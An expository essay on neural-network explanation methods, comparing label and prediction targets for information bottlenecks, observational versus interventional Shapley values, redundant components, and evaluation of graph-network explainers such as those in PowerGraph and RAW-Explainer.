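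All these agreement scores come from ordinary test data, and evidence about inputs unlike the imitation data is mixed. Wallace trained a new network on the digit classifier's answers to pictures of clothes, and it recognised 91.0% of real handwritten digits. The original recognised 99.1%, so the two must have agreed on between 90% and 92% of the digits. Results were worse in more difficult settings. When Stanton and colleagues added random noise or unrelated images to the CIFAR-100 imitation data, the student agreed less with its teacher on ordinary test images. Ilyas and colleagues report that Milli and colleagues tried and failed to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its predictions on random noise. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a researcher can check a new decoder on the unusual inputs that need explaining.

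## Does a prediction target find what the model relies on?

A new decoder can agree with a network on every test input and still use different features to get there. Agreement therefore doesn't reveal which features the network itself relies on. The argument for using the network's predictions as the target starts from the definition of reliance:

1. A network relies on a feature if changing that feature, with the rest held fixed, changes the output. Reliance is therefore a property of the function that the trained network computes.
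2. Labels play no part in this function once training ends.
3. A method for finding what the network relies on should therefore target the output, not the label.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. Together they imply that inputs and labels alone can never show what the network relies on, so a method needs information about the network itself. The third step is a stronger claim. A method can also get this information from its decoder, if the decoder consists of the network's own later layers, and even a suitable target may not be enough.

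### Two networks that share a representation

Suppose two bird classifiers have identical weights up to a layer T, which records both the bird and the background, and differ only in their output layers. One classifier predicts from the bird and the other from the background. As in the earlier coin example, the bird always matches the label, and the background matches it 90% of the time.

Both classifiers have the same T, so I(T;Y) is 1 bit for each. A bottleneck that compresses T, targets the label and trains a new decoder therefore solves the same problem for both and keeps the bird each time. But changing the background would reverse every answer of the classifier that uses it, without changing the other's answers. If the target is the hard prediction instead, the bottleneck keeps the bird for the classifier that uses the bird and the background for the one that uses the background.

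I(T;Ŷ) is also 1 bit for both classifiers, so measuring T's total information about the prediction would not reveal the difference between them. The difference appears only in which part of T the bottleneck keeps.

Last-layer retraining produces real pairs of networks like this, because it replaces the output layer and leaves the earlier layers as they were.

Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with brain recordings. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) explains that a decoder can show whether a brain region contains certain information in a usable format. But the region may not lie on every causal path from input to output. In the primate visual system, about a third of all pairs of areas are connected, so signals can take many routes around any one area.

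If the network's own later layers do the decoding, the output layer affects the result, and a label target often finds the right feature. It can still fail when the feature the network uses is unrelated to the label. Suppose the classifier that relies on the background is tested on pictures in which the background matches the label only half the time, and it gives a probability of 0.9 to the class that the background indicates. Its average cross-entropy against the label is 1.74 bits. Replacing the background with a random one does not change this figure, because the classifier's answers were already unrelated to the label.

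A label-target bottleneck fitted to all these pictures would therefore discard the background at any positive β, even though the background determines every answer. With the hard prediction as the target, the same replacement raises the cross-entropy from 0.15 to 1.74 bits. This difference is a good reason to prefer the prediction target even when the decoder is the network itself.

### Unused features that correlate with the output

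Even with the right target, a correlation between a feature and the model's prediction is not evidence that the model uses the feature. In the coin example, the core feature carried 0.531 bits of information about the prediction of a network that did not use it.

The same problem affects Shapley values, a popular way to divide a model's output among its input features. For each possible order of the features, the method reveals them one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in the expected output. It then averages each feature's credit over all the orders. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) argue that an explanation should satisfy the Dummy axiom, which gives zero credit to a feature that never affects the function's output. They show that Shapley values break this rule when the expected output is calculated using correlations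 in the data.

In their example, the model computes y² and ignores a second feature, x. Nearly all the data have x = 1 and y equal to 1 or 2, so the average output is about 2.5. One rare case has x = 5 and y = 5, which gives an output of 25. Learning that x is 5 identifies this case, so it raises the expected output to 25, just as learning y does. The two features split the increase of 22.5 equally, so x is credited with 11.25 despite having no effect on the output.

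Sundararajan and Najmi found the same thing in a linear model that predicts the progression of diabetes. The model used only three of ten variables, but the other seven also received credit.

The remedy is to intervene on the input. If a researcher chooses the bird and the background by separate coin flips and feeds the resulting images to the classifier that relies on the background, the bird carries 0 bits about the prediction and the background carries 1 bit. Adding noise inside the network is a similar intervention on internal features.

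Even when features are independent, testing them one at a time can miss features that matter only in combination, like group membership in the hiring example. The definition of reliance therefore requires holding the other features fixed.

A drawback of intervention is that breaking correlations can produce inputs that never occur naturally. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, point out that models fitted to the same data, with similar test performance, disagree on inputs unlike that data. They accept using such inputs for debugging and for checking robustness, but they think that for most other purposes people want to know how a model behaves on the kinds of input it is at least supposed to handle.

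### Networks that compute the same function differently

Reliance on input features is a property of the function, so two networks that give the same output for every input must rely on the same input features. They need not rely on the same internal components.

Two networks can both always answer according to the background but compute the answer differently. The direct network has a unit that records the background, and its output copies that unit. The roundabout network has one unit that records the bird and another that records whether the bird and background match. It answers with the bird's class if they match and with the opposite class if they don't, so its answer also follows the background.

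Changing the bird in a picture changes both units of the roundabout network, and the two changes cancel, so neither network relies on the bird as an input feature. But the roundabout network does rely on the bird unit as a component, because replacing that unit's value with a random one while leaving the matching unit alone makes the network's answers random too.

A researcher can detect this difference only by putting the bottleneck on the components, as IBCircuit does with attention heads. The result then depends on the function from the components' values to the output, which differs between the two networks. With a prediction target and the network's own later layers, the bottleneck keeps the background unit in the direct network and both units in the roundabout one.

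In this example, the bottleneck correctly keeps a unit that records the bird. Finding out whether the bird in the picture affects the answer requires a separate test on the input, though a reader could easily conclude that it does from the bottleneck result alone.

### Backup components

Some networks have several components that do the same job, and removing one may then have little effect. Suppose two components each add 1 to the score for "landbird" when they detect a forest, and the score for "waterbird" stays at zero. The table shows what happens when a researcher silences them:

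| Components left working | Probability of "landbird" | Divergence from the original output |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 88% | 0 bits |
| One | 73% | 0.10 bits |
| Neither | 50% | 0.47 bits |

Removing either component alone would not change the hard prediction, so a test that removes one at a time would show no effect from either. A bottleneck with the same target would probably keep only one of them, because keeping the second would add to the penalty without changing the predicted class. Another run could keep the other component. Removing either one does change the soft prediction, but the two separate effects add up to only 0.19 bits, less than half of their joint effect.

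A backup component that stays inactive until another one fails is harder to detect. If a researcher removes the main component and the backup takes over completely, even the soft prediction stays the same. If the researcher also holds the backup at its original, inactive value, removing the main component does change the output. On ordinary inputs the network relies on the main component, not the backup, but the backup matters to anyone who wants to remove a behaviour from the network.

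Researchers can therefore remove components in groups, or search again after disabling the ones they have already found. If a set of components preserves the output, they should describe it only as enough to produce that output, because other sets may be enough as well.

Testing whether the selected inputs are enough for a prediction can favor a different method than testing whether the network needs them. In *RAW-Explainer*, Kubo, Lamichhane and Difallah (2025) study networks that fill gaps in knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities. An explanation here is a small set of links. The paper tests several methods on a knowledge graph of English words, first by keeping only the selected links and then by deleting them. With at least 300 links allowed, keeping only PaGE-Link's selection best preserved the network's ranking of the correct answer. Deleting PG-Explainer's selection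 changed the ranking most. Redundant links could explain the difference, but so could a time limit that can stop PaGE-Link from selecting as many links as the other methods.

### Selectors that encode the answer

In VIBI and similar methods, the selector and the new decoder can develop a code for the network's predictions. For instance, a selector that has seen the whole picture could pick the top left corner whenever the network predicts "landbird" and the bottom right corner whenever it predicts "waterbird". The decoder would learn to predict from the patch's position and ignore its content. It would match every prediction, but the explanations would be corner patches of sky or grass.

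Such a code needs very few patches. An MNIST image has 49 patches of 4×4 pixels, so the position of a single patch can carry up to 5.6 bits, more than the 3.32 bits needed to identify one of ten digits. A choice of four patches can carry 17.7 bits.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, show that popular methods allow this because the selector and the predictor learn together. Their check, EVAL-X, uses a separate predictor, trained on randomly chosen subsets of the input, to estimate the target from any subset. This training gives it no basis for associating positions with answers. Given only the top left corner, it would have to predict from the corner's contents, and the code would no longer work. They also built an explanation method, REAL-X, on the same principle and tested it with radiologists as well as numerical measures.

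EVAL-X's predictor approximates the distribution that generated the data, so it measures how much the selected parts reveal about the label. To check an explanation of a network's predictions, a researcher would have to train this predictor on the network's outputs instead of the labels.

A separate predictor does not address the problem of unused features. If a network identifies a mallard by its bill and the selector picks the lake behind it, the explanation would still pass the check, because the lake is evidence for the answer "waterbird" even though the network did not use it.

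Hase and colleagues also object that the separate predictor may not behave like the network. Kubo and colleagues train their selector with a separate evaluator whose weights are fixed, partly to stop the evaluator from adapting to the selection. On one knowledge graph, they compared the original network with an evaluator trained on graphs with missing links. They scored both by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. When they removed 10% of the links at random, the original network's score fell from 0.462 to 0.130, while the evaluator's fell only from 0.472 to 0.455, so a set of links could be enough for this evaluator but useless to the original network. Kubo and colleagues therefore take the sensible precaution of feeding their final explanations back into the original network.

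### True to the model or true to the data

All these replies require some way of removing or replacing features, and the choice of method can change the explanation as much as the choice of target. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compare two ways of calculating Shapley values. Let f be the model and K the set of features whose values are known. The observational method uses

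E[f(X) | X_K = x_K],

the average output over cases that share the known values. It fills in the unknown features according to their correlations with the known ones. The interventional method uses

E[f(X) | do(X_K = x_K)],

which sets the known features and fills in the others independently of them.

Suppose that two features each have an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and that the model simply outputs the first. For a normally distributed case in which both features equal 1, the calculation is as follows:

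| Feature | Credit if revealed first | Credit if revealed second | Observational value | Interventional value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used by the model | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Ignored by the model | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |

The observational method gives the ignored feature almost half the credit because its value helps predict the other feature. Chen and colleagues found this effect in health data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years. The interventional method gave no credit to body mass index, which the model did not use, but the observational method gave it some.

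Chen and colleagues suggest that the observational method can reveal when a model without access to a sensitive feature may depend on it implicitly through other features. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that someone checking a fair model this way will wrongly conclude that it is sensitive to the feature. Both are right, because they are concerned with different claims. The observational value shows that the model's outputs vary with the sensitive feature among real people, but not that changing the feature alone would change anyone's output. The same distinction applies to gender and gendered words in the Bias in Bios biographies.

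#### Credit risk

Chen and colleagues illustrate being "true to the model" with people whose loan applications a bank has rejected. They trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a lending website, to predict whether a borrower would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by each of the two kinds of Shapley value. They replaced up to ten features with their average values, one at a time in ranked order, and recorded the change in the predicted log odds of default. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking.

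This result was almost guaranteed. In a linear model with coefficients β_i, the interventional value of feature i is

β_i(x_i − μ_i),

where μ_i is the feature's average. Setting the feature to its average lowers the model's score by exactly this amount, so no other ranking can lower it faster. The experiment is still useful as an illustration of what the interventional value means. It doesn't show that applicants could make these changes in reality, or that they would become less likely to default.

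#### Genes and drug response

For the opposite case, Chen and colleagues used gene activity measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. A biologist wants to know which genes determine whether a drug works, and doesn't care about any particular model. So that they knew which genes mattered, Chen and colleagues simulated the drug response as the summed activity of 40 genes chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso model, a type of linear regression that tends to select only a few features from each correlated group.

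Here the observational ranking found more of the 40 genes at every position in the list. If Lasso picks only one of two closely correlated genes, the observational method still gives credit to the other, which may be the one that matters.

Changing the model was as useful for finding the true genes as changing the explanation method. The interventional method found more of them when Chen and colleagues replaced Lasso with Elastic Net, which spreads its coefficients across correlated features. Fitting Elastic Net took seconds, while the observational calculation took six hours on a laptop.

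#### A choice separate from the target

The interventional and observational methods both have a prediction target, although the paper's title might suggest that the observational method has a label target. Both formulas contain the model's output, f(X), and neither contains the label. If Chen and colleagues had trained the model on randomly shuffled drug responses, both methods would have explained a meaningless model. The observational method could find the true genes only because the model had learned something about them.

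The contrast is therefore about how to remove features, and a bottleneck involves the same choice. Measuring I(Z;Ŷ) on ordinary inputs with a new decoder resembles the observational method, because the decoder can use any correlation to make up for what is missing. Replacing parts of the input or the network with independent noise, then running the network's own later layers, resembles the interventional method.

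Chen and colleagues consider the interventional method the best choice for most explanations of models, whereas Freiesleben and König are wary of the unnatural inputs it requires. On the narrower question of what the model relies on, Chen and colleagues have the stronger argument, since an observational method can't separate features that always occur together. Unnatural inputs are a reason to check the result with several kinds of replacement. Chen and colleagues also suggest describing the input by independent factors where possible, because the two methods then agree.

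### When the world is the object of study

The leukaemia example suggests that labels are the better target when the aim is to understand drug response rather than a model. A biologist could measure each gene's information about the response itself, whereas using a model's predictions would introduce the model's mistakes.

Researchers distinguish these two aims when explaining graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules and power lines as nodes and links. With a "phenomenon" focus, they look for what supports the true label, while with a "model" focus, they look for what produces the network's output. *PowerGraph* (Varbella, Amara and colleagues, 2024) adopts this distinction from an earlier evaluation framework and uses the phenomenon focus.

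Varbella and colleagues studied cascading failures in power grids. When one line fails, the others have to carry its load, and some may fail in turn. They simulated many such events on four grids and trained neural networks to predict from the state of the grid whether more lines would fail and whether customers would lose power. The best networks reached a balanced accuracy above 97% on every grid. For events in which both happened, the simulation also recorded which lines failed in the cascade, and these lines served as the correct explanation.

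Varbella and colleagues then measured how well each explanation method found the lines that failed, and how much the network's prediction depended on the lines the method selected. Most methods did well on only one of these tests. On three of the grids, two gradient-based methods, Saliency and Integrated Gradients, were the most faithful to the network but selected none of the lines that failed. On two grids the network's prediction did not depend on the failed lines, and on a third it depended on them only slightly.

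This is possible because the lines fail after the moment the network's input describes. Their failure is part of how the blackout happens, but a network could predict the blackout from other signs, such as an overloaded grid. A grid operator deciding which lines to reinforce needs an explanation of the blackout itself, while an engineer who wants to know whether to trust the network's warnings needs to know what the network relies on. The evidence is thin for the largest grid, where Varbella and colleagues had only 11 events to explain.

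One method, GSAT, which builds an information bottleneck into the network's attention to links, did fairly well on both tests. On the smallest grid, it found the failed lines with a balanced accuracy of about 0.9, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

Kubo and colleagues also aim to explain the phenomenon. Their method searches for a small set of links that leads the network to the true answer, whatever it originally predicted. The network still does the final scoring, so the method combines a label target with the network's own layers.

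Such a score can reveal little about the network, as a simple comparison shows. Kubo and colleagues also selected links by a random walk from the entity in the question, without using the network. On the graph of English words, with 1,000 links, the random walk scored 0.515 and their method 0.521. With 50 links the difference was larger, at 0.434 against 0.489. With a different network, the random walk did better at five of the seven selection sizes. Links near the question evidently help a network find the right answer, but a selection made without the network can't show what is particular to that network.

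Kubo and colleagues also offer measures they describe as model-focused, which compare the rank of the true answer before and after the intervention. If the network's first choice changes from one wrong answer to another while the true answer stays in second place, these measures record no change. To evaluate an explanation of the network's prediction, the measures would need to track the answer the network gave.

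Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, take the opposite position. They argue that a network may have learned patterns that differ from human labels, and that explanations must reflect "the model's behavior, not the oracle". Their test of this, called pertinence, needs no correct explanation to compare with:

1. Delete the links one at a time, starting with the one that the explanation ranks highest, and record the network's output after each deletion.
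2. Stop when the prediction changes, or after 100 deletions.
3. Repeat the deletions in random order several times.
4. Calculate how often the explanation's order has lowered the output more than a random order has after the same number of deletions.

Deleting links in any order makes a graph less natural, so comparing the results with random deletions makes a high score less likely to come from the damage alone. Nerini and colleagues tested eight methods on ten tasks, with about two million explanations. They report that several widely used methods gave stable results but had very low pertinence, so a method can evidently produce the same explanation every time without identifying what the network uses.

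Their position is right for someone who has to audit a network, but the grid operator's case shows that it is too strong as a general rule. The word "faithful" adds to the confusion because Nerini and colleagues use it for explanations that match the model, while Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, uses it for explanations that match the true relationships in the data.

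Li generated 10,000 credit scores from a known formula and trained several kinds of model on them, all with low error. The average Shapley value for length of credit history should have been 31.25, but it ranged from 27.7 for a support vector machine to 35.4 for a convolutional network. Li treats these differences as a failure of explanation. But each value could be correct as an explanation of its own model, because models with similar accuracy can weight the features differently.

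Freiesleben and König trace many such disputes to a failure to specify what an explanation is about. They ask researchers to state first what they want to explain, which may be the prediction Ŷ, the true outcome Y or an element inside the model. Researchers should then state what explains it, such as the inputs or the training data, and whether they are claiming an association or a cause. For a bottleneck, the choice of what to explain determines the target, and the choice between association and cause determines whether the method has to intervene.

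### What each combination supports

The two choices give four combinations, each of which supports a different claim:

| Target | Intervention on the input or network | Claim that a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Label | No | This part contains information about the label on these inputs. |
| Prediction | No | This part helps predict the network's answers on these inputs. |
| Label | Yes | Changing this part makes the network more or less accurate. |
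| Prediction | Yes | The network's answer depends on this part, for these inputs and this kind of change. |

Only interventions support a claim about reliance. With a label target, they can show that a component helps or harms accuracy, which is what someone repairing the network needs to know. But finding no effect doesn't mean that the network ignores the component. In the example with balanced backgrounds, replacing the background reversed half of the network's answers but left the cross-entropy against the label unchanged. A prediction target would have detected those reversals.

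Even without an intervention, a prediction target is useful for forecasting. If water in the background correlates with the answer "waterbird", a user can predict the network's answers on similar pictures, whether or not the network uses the water. The forecast may fail if the correlation changes, for example in photographs of ducks away from water.

None of the four combinations shows what causes the outcome in the world. A gene that is highly informative about drug response may only be correlated with the gene that affects it, and intervening on a model changes only the model's output. Chen and colleagues therefore describe their ranking as a way to choose genes for further testing. Such a test would alter a gene's activity in cells and measure whether the drug response changes.
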